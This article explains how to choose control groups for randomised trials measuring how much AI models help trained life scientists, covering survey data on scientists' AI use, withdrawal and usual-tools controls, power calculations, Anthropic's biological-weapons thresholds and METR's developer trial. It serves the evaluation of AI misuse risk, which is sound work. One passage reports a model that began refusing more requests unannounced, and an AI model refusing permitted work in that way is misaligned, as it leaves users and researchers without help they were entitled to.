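# Control groups for AI uplift trials when scientists already use AI daily

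## What an uplift trial compares, and why experts make it hard

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give the system to some participants, withhold it from the others and compare the results. Uplift is the change that access causes relative to a stated alternative, so uplift over a web search is a different quantity from uplift over last year's chatbot. The AI systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with people who run such trials, lists applications from programming and legal work to biological threats, and reports that the results increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing AI. Trained scientists are difficult to study this way because most of them already use AI.

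### Two arms and a random draw

The simplest uplift trial compares two groups, called arms. Suppose 200 biologists agree to attempt a planning task, and a computer randomly assigns 100 to an AI arm, which gets the model, and 100 to a control arm, which does not. Before anyone starts, the researchers define the outcome as whether graders pass the finished plan. If 30 people pass in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm, the difference in success rates is 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio (the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's) is 1.5. Readers need both numbers because success rates of 3% and 2% would also give a ratio of 1.5, but a difference of only one point. They also need the margin of error. Here the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the trial could not rule out that the model had no effect.

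The random draw makes the arms comparable. If the biologists chose their own arm, the AI arm would fill up with people who like AI, who might also be younger, quicker with computers or more eager to do well. A higher pass rate could then come from any of those traits. The draw doesn't depend on any of these traits, or on ones nobody thought to measure, so the arms differ at the start only by chance, which the confidence interval accounts for.

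Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, the results the same person would have under each condition. Write Y(1) for a biologist's result with the AI system and Y(0) for her result without it, scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Her own uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because she does the task only once, in one arm. But the trial can estimate the average uplift. Assignment doesn't depend on anyone's Y(1) or Y(0), so the AI arm's pass rate estimates the average of Y(1) over all 200 people, the control arm's pass rate estimates the average of Y(0), and the difference estimates the average uplift. An average uplift of ten percentage points could mean that 10 biologists in every 100 would pass only with the model and none would pass only without it, or that 18 would pass only with it and 8 only without it, and the trial's totals would look the same in both cases.

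All this holds only if Y(1) and Y(0) each have one definite meaning and one participant's assignment doesn't affect the other participants' results. Paskov and colleagues argue that language models make both conditions unusually hard to meet. With trained scientists, the first problem is Y(0), because "her result without AI" is hard to define for someone who has worked with AI every day for two years.

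### Why assessors care about trained life scientists

Someone assessing biological risk wants to know what more a person with harmful intent could do with a model than without it. This again compares two potential outcomes, but for a population that no trial can recruit. Researchers therefore rely on stand-ins such as students, professionals or domain experts, and Paskov and colleagues point out that these people's motives and constraints differ from a real attacker's.

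The argument for using trained life scientists as the stand-ins is that they already have most of what a novice lacks: they know what to ask a model, can often tell a wrong answer from a right one, and have practice at the bench. They may be held back by a single gap, perhaps a technique from a neighbouring speciality, and a model that fills it could matter more than one that tutors a beginner through everything. History offers some support for this. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence institute.

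The main counterargument is that novices outnumber trained biologists many times over, so a small uplift for each novice could add more risk in total. Experts may also have little left to gain. These are good reasons to test novices too, but we can't infer the size of expert uplift from a null result among novices.

### How many scientists already use AI

Headline figures mostly count researchers who use AI at all. Wiley's release *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) draws on the publisher's August 2025 survey of 2,430 researchers; the 84% was up from 57% a year earlier. The site Digital Scholarship (2025) quotes a lower figure from the same findings, 62%, for those using AI specifically for research and publication tasks. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, from the publisher Elsevier, reports that 58% had used AI tools for work by 2025. Cursor, the Eindhoven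 university newspaper, puts that sample at 3,200. These figures are of little use for designing a trial, because they group scientists who once tried a chatbot, and could easily join a control arm, with scientists who open one every morning and would be harder to place there.

Fewer surveys asked how often scientists use AI. The journal *Nature* did, in a poll that the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) also asked, in *AI in Science*, a project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. So did Springer Nature (2026), in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*. Library Learning Space (2026) summarised a survey by Research Solutions, a company that sells research software. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, described a survey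 that the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two large German research organisations, invited all their staff to take.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, via Daily Caller News Foundation | June 2026 | 1,907 scientists | some form of AI model, for research | 25% daily, 26% weekly, 15% monthly, 34% never |
| Codreanu and colleagues | published September 2026 | over 600 scientists | "some form of AI" | nearly half daily |
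| Springer Nature | March 2026 | 10,480 researchers, 117 countries | AI for gathering information and editing | nearly 50% "frequent" |
| Research Solutions, via Library Learning Space | published June 2026 | over 400 academic and corporate professionals | AI tools | 58% daily or more |
| Max Planck Institute | June 2024 | 6,215 researchers | AI tools in general | 25.9% daily or more, 22.2% never |

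Differences in wording account for some of the spread. "Some form of AI" includes specialised models such as protein-structure predictors, which scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues used about as much as coding assistants, so some daily AI users may not use a chatbot every day. The table also can't be used to infer a trend over time. Daily use in Germany in 2024 matches daily use in the *Nature* poll two years later, but Wiley and Elsevier each found a sharp rise when they repeated their own surveys, so the match probably reflects different samples and questions.

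People with strong feelings about AI, in either direction, also have more reason to answer a survey about it, and the highest figure for daily use here comes from a vendor. The releases and summaries rarely give a response rate. One can be calculated for Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers*, which is based on 2,459 complete answers from 90,091 invitations, or only 2.7%. The rate for a 2025 survey of scientists who program is unknown because anyone could pass the link on, according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

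AI use among life scientists alone is even harder to measure. The Ithaka S+R survey, from February and March 2024, asked "Do you use generative AI in your own research?" Of its 770 biomedical respondents, 63% had used it at some point, but only 7% used it regularly. Those figures are now dated. In March 2026, 79% of respondents to a Microbiology Society survey, reported in *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026), said they currently used AI in their research, but the survey had only 63 respondents. A market-research release, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) in Life Science*, claims a figure of 87% among 408 respondents. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) covers 760 scientists who program, 264 of them life scientists. Across all fields, the most common answer on how often they programmed with AI was "Sometimes".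 About as many used it most of the time or always as had never tried it or had stopped using it.

Scientists' use of AI can be estimated without a questionnaire. The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts, which found stylistic marks of AI in at least 13.5% of those from 2024. This figure covers only the use of AI for writing.

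AI companies' logs cover only people who use AI, so they cannot show how common its use is among scientists, but they do show what scientists use it for. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, writing and communication made up 32% of Claude's research sessions but 16% of researchers' working time, while data collection made up 11.5% of sessions but 28.6% of working time. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern among 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, with reading and writing making up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A biologist may therefore use AI every day and still have little experience using it for the task in the trial.

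A designer who recruits life scientists in late 2026 should probably expect a quarter to a half of them to use AI daily and at most a third to be unfamiliar with it. The designer should also ask each recruit about their AI use on the trial's task, because no published survey can establish that.

### Four difficulties

AI-naive experts, meaning trained scientists who have not used modern AI models for their work, are scarce and differ from their colleagues. At the *Nature* poll's rate, a recruiter would have to approach about three scientists to find one who never uses AI. Non-users tend to be senior. In Springer Nature's data, around 48% of researchers with under three years' experience reported frequent use, compared with around 34% of those with twenty years or more. Non-users are probably also more sceptical, since users in the Max Planck Institute's survey viewed AI more favourably. A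 trial confined to AI-naive experts would therefore measure uplift for an older, more sceptical group with no practice at prompting. The alternative is to recruit habitual users, meaning scientists who routinely use AI models at work. The trial's designers must then decide whether controls stop using AI, keep their usual tools or switch to a specified older model, and Y(0) means something different in each case.

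Participants also know which arm they are in, since a chatbot has no equivalent of the placebo pill used in drug trials. Their beliefs about AI, or about having missed out on it, can then change how hard they try and how well they do, which is called an expectancy effect. Whether this is an error depends on the study's purpose. Paskov and colleagues observe that researchers measuring the model's own capability should treat it as a nuisance, whereas those studying realistic use might count it as part of AI's effect.

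Contamination occurs when control participants who were assigned to work without AI use it anyway. It is rare in trials of unlicensed drugs, which patients cannot get elsewhere, but scientists can use a rival AI product on their phones. In a survey of 150 scientists in biopharma and related industries, 45% used public AI tools for work through personal accounts (Buntz, 2026, *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*). The sample is small and comes from a vendor, but the result is consistent with Springer Nature's finding that only 11% of researchers had institutional funding for their main AI tool. Blocking AI on an employer's network does not stop scientists from using a private subscription on their phones. If the AI helps, contamination raises the control arm's success rate and reduces the measured uplift.

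Finally, the model may change while the study runs. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests though its name hadn't changed, and that the team had lost access to the earlier snapshot, a fixed and identified version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same point in their work, the comparison may still be valid, but it estimates the effect of a changing product. If some participants do the task before the update and others after it, Y(1) no longer describes the outcome of a single treatment.

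### How the practitioners' problems sort

The interview study comes closest to a survey of people who have met these difficulties in practice. Paskov and colleagues started from a search of published trials, asked each contact for further names, approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each in government, at an AI company and elsewhere. Fourteen were at US institutions. The interviews covered 16 studies, including six on biology and seven on worst-case misuse. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least two arms. Three will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The median study had 110 participants, and at that size the invented trial above would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

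From the transcripts the researchers drew nine problems and rated how far each one stems from language models.

| Rating | Meaning | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Native to language models | Other trials offer weak precedents or none | The model changes during the study |
| Transformed by them | Precedents exist, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing the control condition; uneven and changing skill with AI; contamination and spillover between participants; expectancy effects |
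| Intensified by them | Familiar, and the usual remedies largely work | Outcome measures that cover only some routes to a goal; recruiting the right people; secrecy about methods; carrying results over to other models and later dates |

Two of the researchers rated each problem, a third settled disagreements, and they describe the result as a heuristic. RAND, the US research institute where the work began, first issued it in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a series whose papers may not have been peer reviewed. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, so the paper has little information about trials that developers run in-house.

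Expectancy effects, contamination and changing models are all in the upper two rows, where borrowed methods help least. The scarcity of AI-naive experts falls under recruitment, in the bottom row, but that rating is open to dispute for trained scientists. Paskov and colleagues treat recruitment as a familiar problem. That seems right for their typical case, a law student standing in for a lawyer whose time costs too much, because a larger budget would fix it. But more money would not produce young, capable virologists who have never worked with AI. The interviews also date from the summer of 2025, and if AI use has kept rising since then, as the repeated surveys suggest, such scientists are even scarcer now.

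## Deciding what the AI group is compared with

Experts unfamiliar with AI are scarce, so a trial designer will usually recruit habitual users and must then decide what the control group can use. In the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, some control groups were limited to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others were given a human expert or alternative software.

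Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control arm from a baseline, an outside reference point for judging whether an effect is large, such as the tools available in a given year. A trial can have a control arm that uses today's tools and a baseline of 2023, provided the researchers explain how they get from one to the other. Problems start when readers mistake the control arm for the baseline. One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete and other aids in their editors before Copilot, so its measured effect is "always relative to something". The comparison point is hard to identify for language models because people add them to their existing tools instead of replacing any single one.

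### Five possible comparisons

Four of the candidates below are control arms that a trial can recruit. The fifth is a baseline from before language models.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Decision it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-naive experts, split between both arms | The model's effect on scientists new to AI | Whether access would help experts who have so far stayed away from AI | Few exist, and they differ from colleagues who use AI |
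| Withdrawal control | The effect of the study model against no AI, for people used to having AI | How much scientists would lose if access stopped | Losing a familiar tool may itself lower performance |
| Usual-tools control | What the study model adds to the tools scientists already have | Whether to release one more model | Tools vary between people and keep changing, and the effect is often small |
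| Reference-model control | The study model's advantage over one named model | Whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than an older one | It leaves out whatever the older model already contributed |
| Baseline from before language models | The total effect of AI since a chosen date | How far AI has raised risk overall | The people, the tasks and the internet have changed too |

A trial that recruits only AI-naive experts and randomises them makes a fair comparison, but everyone in its AI arm is a beginner at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, and that the same person might do much better after six months of learning. Training the AI arm would address this, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models'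 chemical and biological capabilities, that a course given only to that arm may teach the subject as well as prompting. They suggest training both arms, which would make the controls slightly less AI-naive even though they can't use AI in the trial.

Withdrawal controls are easier to recruit, since any habitual user will do, and their rule is simple to state. But they may perform badly for reasons unrelated to what people can achieve without AI. McCaslin and colleagues note that when researchers test humans as a baseline for a model, too little time, poor tools or weak incentives artificially lower the human score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. The same applies to withdrawal controls. A biologist who has let her reference manager, old scripts and contacts in neighbouring labs lapse because a chatbot replaced them will need other tools and support once the chatbot is blocked.

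Scientists in a usual-tools control group keep working with the tools they normally use. McCaslin and colleagues cite a definition that measures uplift against "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)", but for a habitual AI user in 2026, those tools include a chatbot. The designer also has to decide whether scientists in the AI arm keep their own tools. If the study model replaces those tools, the result includes the time and effort of switching to an unfamiliar product. If the scientists keep their tools and gain the study model, some of the benefit may come from checking two models against each other, which McCaslin and colleagues say can raise performance.

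A usual-tools control can also make a misuse trial understate how much a study model without safeguards would add. For safety, researchers typically replace the dangerous task with a harmless one of similar difficulty. A commercial chatbot will help with the harmless task but might refuse the dangerous one, so the control arm may get help that a real attacker would not. The designer can limit this by determining which control tools would refuse the real request, and excluding or restricting them.

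A reference-model control gives everyone in the control group the same identified model, which removes the variation between people's own tools. It suits a developer comparing a new release with its predecessor, and with care researchers can link several such comparisons across model generations. But if the reference model is much weaker than the AI the controls use at work, they lose some of the help they normally have.

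For a baseline from before language models, researchers would need results on the same task from, say, 2021, or a convincing imitation of the conditions scientists worked in then. Old results rarely match a new trial's task and grading. Scientists also weren't randomly assigned to do the task in 2021 or 2026, so the two groups may differ in ways other than their access to AI.

### One model, three uplift figures

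An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a large group of biologists, all habitual users, face a planning task that graders pass or fail. The same biologists would pass at four different rates under four conditions:

- N, with the study model: 60%
- U, with their usual AI tools: 52%
- W, with AI withdrawn for the trial: 34%
- P, if they had never used AI at all: 40%

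The study model's uplift is 8 points against usual tools (N − U), 26 points against withdrawal (N − W) and 20 points against never having used AI (N − P). All three figures are correct for the same model, people and task.

They are linked by simple arithmetic. The 26 points against withdrawal consist of the 20 points that AI adds over a career without it, plus a 6-point penalty for taking AI away from people who rely on it:

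N − W = (N − P) + (P − W) = 20 + 6

The 20 points, in turn, consist of 12 that the biologists already get from their usual tools and 8 that the study model adds:

N − P = (U − P) + (N − U) = 12 + 8

So a withdrawal control overstates the total effect of AI in this example, and a usual-tools control leaves out more than half of it.

The differences matter most when a decision depends on a cut-off. McCaslin and colleagues offer developers sample passages, including a list of results that would raise a model's risk level. One entry is a "Novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points", with no comparison group specified. If a company adopted a similar rule for experts with a cut-off of 15 points, the invented model would exceed it when compared with users whose AI had been withdrawn, but stay well under it when compared with users who kept their usual tools. The choice of control arm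 would therefore determine whether the model's risk level rose.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard form for stating results. Each claim has to name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, what that change is measured against, and the study period. In the invented trial, the claim might read: "Among biologists who use AI routinely, one day's access to the study model raised the pass rate on this task by 8 points compared with their usual tools in October 2026", followed by the interval. Without the phrase "compared with their usual tools", a reader could easily mistake the 8 points for the total effect of AI.

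### Why nobody can observe P

For many questions about risk, P is the quantity of interest, because it represents what these scientists could do in a world without AI. No trial of habitual users can measure it, because randomization only affects what happens to people from today onwards, and P depends on a past that didn't happen. In potential-outcomes notation, Y(0) for a habitual user must specify their past AI use. Losing AI today after two years of daily use and never having had it are different conditions, and a researcher can assign only the first.

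AI-naive experts haven't been influenced by regular AI use, but they may differ from habitual users in other ways that affect their performance. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that the naive experts a recruiter can find pass 46% of the time without AI, because they are more senior than the habitual users. Comparing that with the habitual users' 60% gives an uplift of 14 points, when the true figure for habitual users is 20. Statisticians can adjust for seniority, field and publication record, but they can't easily adjust for whatever led some scientists to adopt AI when their colleagues didn't. If that trait also affects performance on the task, some of the bias remains. Randomising the naive experts between arms would give a sound estimate of uplift, but only for naive experts, who may gain more or less than habitual users do.

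Withdrawn users come from the right population, but their past AI use may change how well they work without it. They may be out of practice at searching the literature by hand, have built their working methods around a tool they no longer have, or resent losing it. In the example, these effects lower their performance by 6 points. That figure is an assumption, and the effect could even go the other way. A biologist who has spent two years asking a chatbot to explain unfamiliar techniques may have learned a good deal, and might do better without AI today than if she had never used it. If W were 44% and P still 40%, a withdrawal control would give an uplift of 16 points and understate the total effect of AI.

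A scientist's own record from before she used AI is a flawed comparison, because she was less experienced then and probably nobody set her the same task under the same conditions. Researchers could instead randomise people at the start of their careers, giving half of them AI and withholding it from the rest for several years. Even if people agreed to this, the results would arrive long after developers had replaced the models they tested.

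A trial can sometimes put limits on the answer. Suppose that giving up AI never leaves scientists better off than never having started, so W is no higher than P, and that scientists with their usual AI tools do at least as well as they would have done had they never used AI, so P is no higher than U. Then N − P lies between N − U and N − W, or between 8 and 26 points in the example. The range is wide, and either assumption can fail. The first fails if people learn lasting skills from AI, and the second fails if AI misleads them on this kind of task or has worn away skills that still matter. But a trial with both a usual-tools arm and a withdrawal arm shows how much the answer depends on things nobody can observe, which a trial with one control arm cannot do.

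### What each comparison costs in participants

The comparisons also differ enormously in price. A common rule of thumb for a two-arm trial with a pass-or-fail outcome is

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of participants in each arm, p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them, both written as proportions. The rule gives 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

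For the comparison between the study model and withdrawal, p is 0.47 and d is 0.26, so n = 16 × 0.47 × 0.53 / 0.0676, or about 60 people per arm. For the comparison with usual tools, p is 0.56 and d is 0.08, so n = 16 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.0064, or about 620 per arm. The second comparison needs about ten times as many people because its effect is less than a third as large and n is inversely proportional to d².

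Recruiting 1,240 trained life scientists is beyond most budgets. Only three of the studies Paskov and colleagues covered, in any field, had more than 1,000 participants. A trial of the median size of the studies they covered, 55 people per arm, would have roughly a 14% chance of detecting the hypothetical 8-point effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level, 0.005, for new causal claims, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At that level, the 16 in the formula rises to about 27, so the two comparisons need about 100 and just over 1,000 people per arm.

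A team with money for 120 scientists can detect an effect against withdrawal but probably not against usual tools, so it has a practical reason to choose withdrawal even if the decision concerns the next release. A developer hoping for a reassuring result has a reason to choose usual tools, because a trial of that size would probably miss an effect. With 60 people per arm and an observed difference of 8 percentage points in the pass rate, the 95% confidence interval for uplift over usual tools would run from about −10 to +26 points. The developer could report "no significant uplift" in a press release, even though the interval is compatible with the model raising the pass rate by 25 points.

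### The reference point in Anthropic's policy

A trial meant to inform a company's safety decisions should use the reference point in that company's framework, if the framework has one. Many frameworks don't make theirs clear. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, capability thresholds often refer to increasing human abilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the humans in the comparison have AI. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. The same paper reports that OpenAI rarely uses the word and, in a 2024 document, applied it to the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, with no human performance involved.

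Anthropic, which makes Claude, has been more explicit, and changes in its wording affect the choice of control arm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that March, set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective that July, replaced them with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only.

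| Version | Threshold | Who receives the help | Stated reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CBRN-3 | People with basic scientific training, funding and up to a year | "2023-level online resources" |
| March 2025 | CBRN-4 | A team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists | No year given |
| July 2026 | Non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | No year given |
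| July 2026 | Novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with recent PhDs from top programmes | "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |

The 2025 clause compares "what potential attackers could achieve with full model access versus 2023-level online resources". In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that "This comparison is hard to make in practice" and said it aimed to measure risk "relative to the world in 2023". Chatbots were already online in 2023, so it is unclear whether "online resources" includes them. McCaslin and colleagues describe the phrase as one way to specify a control arm and interpret it as excluding AI. On that reading, a trial needs a control group without AI access.

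Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons in May, and the July text counts the AI models of 2023 among the things a team would have anyway. This threshold therefore calls for a different trial, in which the control group uses one of the best models from 2023 (a reference-model control). An AI-free control would overstate the uplift for this purpose, because the result would include help that a 2023 chatbot could already provide.

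This is also the threshold that concerns trained scientists most directly. A model crosses it if a capable team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists. A suitable trial could have three arms: teams with the study model, teams with a 2023 model, and teams with a 2023 model plus a specialist. If the teams with the study model performed about as well as those with the specialist, and clearly better than those with only the older model, that would be evidence that AI can replace the specialist. There is precedent for giving controls access to human experts in some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. The trial would be expensive because the unit of comparison is a team and such specialists are by definition hard to hire.

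Giving scientists a 2023 model in 2026 doesn't reproduce how they would have worked with it in 2023. They have had three more years to learn how to prompt, so they may get more out of the old model than anyone did at the time, which would reduce the measured uplift. They have also lost the better tools they use at work, which would increase it. The trial cannot separate the two effects, so a careful report would give both as reasons for caution.

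### A fixed reference point or a moving one

Anthropic's 2023 baseline is fixed, while "usual tools" and "the previous model" improve every year. People who work on these trials disagree about which kind of baseline to prefer, and both kinds can mislead.

The argument against a moving reference point is that it hides gradual change. One interviewee described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water. McCaslin and colleagues describe a "ratcheting" effect in model testing, where comparisons with ever more capable models obscure how capable the newest one is in absolute terms. In the invented example, this could happen if the biologists would have passed 40% of the time without AI, 46% with a first generation of models, 52% with the tools they now use and 60% with the study model. A company that compares each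 release with the one before would see gains of 6, 6 and 8 points. If its rule requires new safeguards only after a gain of 10 points, no release would trigger them, even though the pass rate has risen from 40% to 60%.

Companies can also share responsibility for uplift. If two companies release equally good models in the same month, each can truthfully argue that its own adds nothing, given the other's, even though together they have raised the pass rate from 52% to 60%. Anthropic calls such reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and sets conditions on its own use of it. If the company judges the absolute risk from AI across the industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of how its models compare with theirs and what it gains by continuing. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and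 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.

The first argument against a fixed reference point is practical. McCaslin and colleagues observed in 2025 that parts of the internet already differed from their 2023 state, because search engines had built in AI and AI-written text had spread across websites. A control arm with "2023-level" resources therefore needs blocked sites, restricted search engines or an archived copy of the web. Each year, these conditions take more work to recreate and are less like the participants' normal working conditions.

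A more serious objection is that a fixed reference point may not match what anyone would really use instead of the new model. If a developer withholds a model, a scientist with harmful intent will use whatever else is available now, not the tools of 2023. Paskov and colleagues note that open models and AI features in everyday software keep changing what a realistic comparison would be. A fixed reference point also stops being useful for telling models apart. In the example, a new model that was no better than the biologists' usual tools would still show 12 points of uplift over P. A 10-point rule would therefore count every new release as dangerous, even if it added nothing to what the biologists could already do.

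Much of the disagreement goes away once the decision is specified. Only a fixed reference point can show whether AI has made a kind of harm so much easier that society needs new defences, because that question is about the cumulative rise. A moving one is needed to judge whether releasing this particular model would make things worse, because that depends on what people could use instead. People still disagree about how much of "what people could use instead" a developer may treat as given. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep it, so it belongs in the comparison permanently. A commercial chatbot may not stay available in its current form, because its owner can add safeguards or switch it off. If each company treats the others' chatbots as given, all of them can justify a level of risk that they could have lowered together. A usual-tools result alone therefore seems a weak basis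 for deciding that a model needs no safeguards.

If the budget allows a full-sized comparison with usual tools, adding a withdrawal arm costs little. The invented trial has about 620 biologists in its AI arm, so roughly 30 in the withdrawal arm would be enough to detect the 26-point difference with the same 80% power. A few dozen more would narrow the estimate usefully. The researchers could then report both what the study model adds to today's tools and what scientists from the same pool do with no AI. If a developer cited only the smaller number, readers of the report could see that the developer had omitted the larger one.

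## Asking daily AI users to work without it

A withdrawal arm needs habitual users who will give up AI for the whole trial. Some refuse, and if they are the people who gain most from AI, the measured uplift is too small. Others agree but work worse without AI than if they had never used it, which makes the measured uplift too large. Researchers can't judge the size of either error unless they know how each recruit used AI beforehand.

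### Measuring earlier AI use

A recruitment questionnaire needs to collect more detail about AI use than the published surveys do, because two biologists who both use a chatbot every day may lose very different amounts of help when they work without it.

| Question for recruits | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which AI tools have you used for work in the past month? | Losing a chatbot means little to someone who only uses a protein-structure predictor |
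| On how many of your last ten working days did you use each one? | People disagree about what "regularly" means |
| For which tasks, including tasks like the one in this trial? | Someone who uses AI to polish her English may lose nothing on a planning task |
| Do you have paid access, and who pays? | Paid plans often include stronger models, and scientists can take a private subscription anywhere |
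| Do you use agents, which carry out many steps of work on their own? | Agent users hand over whole pieces of work and may be the least willing to take them back |
| When you are stuck, do you ask AI for the answer or for an explanation? | People who ask for answers may get less practice |

How people use AI when they are stuck may matter more than how often they use it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that enforces no limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work while one uses AI in place of practice and the other uses it to practise better. Only the second is still building skill, and researchers can't distinguish the two by counting chatbot sessions.

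Self-reports also need checking. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) could check them in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* because they ran the AI assistant themselves. Of the 37 participants who said they hadn't used it, 84% had sent it no messages. That is reassuring, but participants were asked about a session that had just ended, and people probably remember a whole month less well. A trial could ask recruits to open their own chat history and count the days on which they started a conversation. Researchers would see only the count, so scientists wouldn't have to share chats containing unpublished results. Employers' logs are a poorer check because they miss personal accounts.

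Frequent use doesn't guarantee skill, so a short practical test is worth adding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) admitted only programmers who had tried AI coding assistants at least a few times, yet some of them still asked the assistant whether it could see their code. Their recruitment survey also included five questions on the kind of programming the trial involved, so the researchers could compare the arms on relevant knowledge as well as experience. These measurements have to be taken before assignment, because a scientist who has just learned that she must work without AI may describe her dependence on it differently.

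Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using this information to filter recruits, train them, adjust the analysis afterwards or stratify the random draw. To stratify, researchers sort recruits into groups, such as agent users, other daily users and occasional users, and randomise separately within each group. Without stratification, chance can leave one arm with a larger share of daily users than the other. Suppose 40% of recruits are daily users and each arm has 60 people. In one trial in 20, the arms' shares of daily users would differ by more than about 17 points. If daily users' pass rate were 20 points below everyone else's, a gap of that size would shift the uplift estimate by about 3.5 points. The usual confidence interval accounts for such chance imbalances, but stratifying makes them rarer and narrows the interval. It also ensures that each group has people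 in both arms, so researchers can estimate uplift separately for daily and occasional users.

### Why some experts still don't use AI

The questionnaire will identify a few AI-naive experts, and their reasons for avoiding AI affect what a trial can learn from them. They are older and more sceptical on average, and they may work in fields where a chatbot is of little use, or for employers that forbid it to protect confidential data. Those whose employers ban AI are the most useful for a trial, because they didn't choose to avoid it and may have the same attitudes as colleagues elsewhere who use it daily. But employers with strict rules also differ from others in what they work on and whom they hire, and some of their staff will have used AI at home.

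Attitude can affect the AI arm as well. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied doctors in Norway who perform colonoscopies, before, during and after they used software that marks possible polyps on the screen (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). With the software, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. Experienced doctors didn't improve. The researchers suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such software and so use it less effectively, although their existing skill could also explain the result. In an uplift trial, a sceptical virologist might open the study model twice, dislike the answers and go back to her textbooks. Her result would count as low uplift, even though she had hardly used the model. Trial staff could at least use logs from the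 AI arm to count how often this happened.

### METR's developer trial

METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, met widespread refusal when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The experiment began in August 2025, after a trial earlier that year found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. Ten developers from that trial took part again and 47 new ones joined. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own open-source projects, across 143 repositories. Developers described each task in advance, a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

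METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the earlier trial. A larger share of developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them to work on tasks they chose. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

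METR estimated that allowing AI changed task completion time by −18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. An 18% reduction in time per task would let a developer finish about 22% more tasks in the same number of hours. METR describes its data as only very weak evidence about how much the speed-up has grown, and the apparently large change among returning developers since the earlier trial comes only from those who were willing to come back.

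METR thinks the data understate the true speed-up, because the missing developers and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most. It blames the refusals mainly on rising expectations of AI, but acknowledges that the pay cut probably contributed. Nobody can separate the two effects, because pay fell and AI tools improved between the same two trials. Measuring the speed-up was also difficult because developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, or that they now chose different kinds of task because they had agents.

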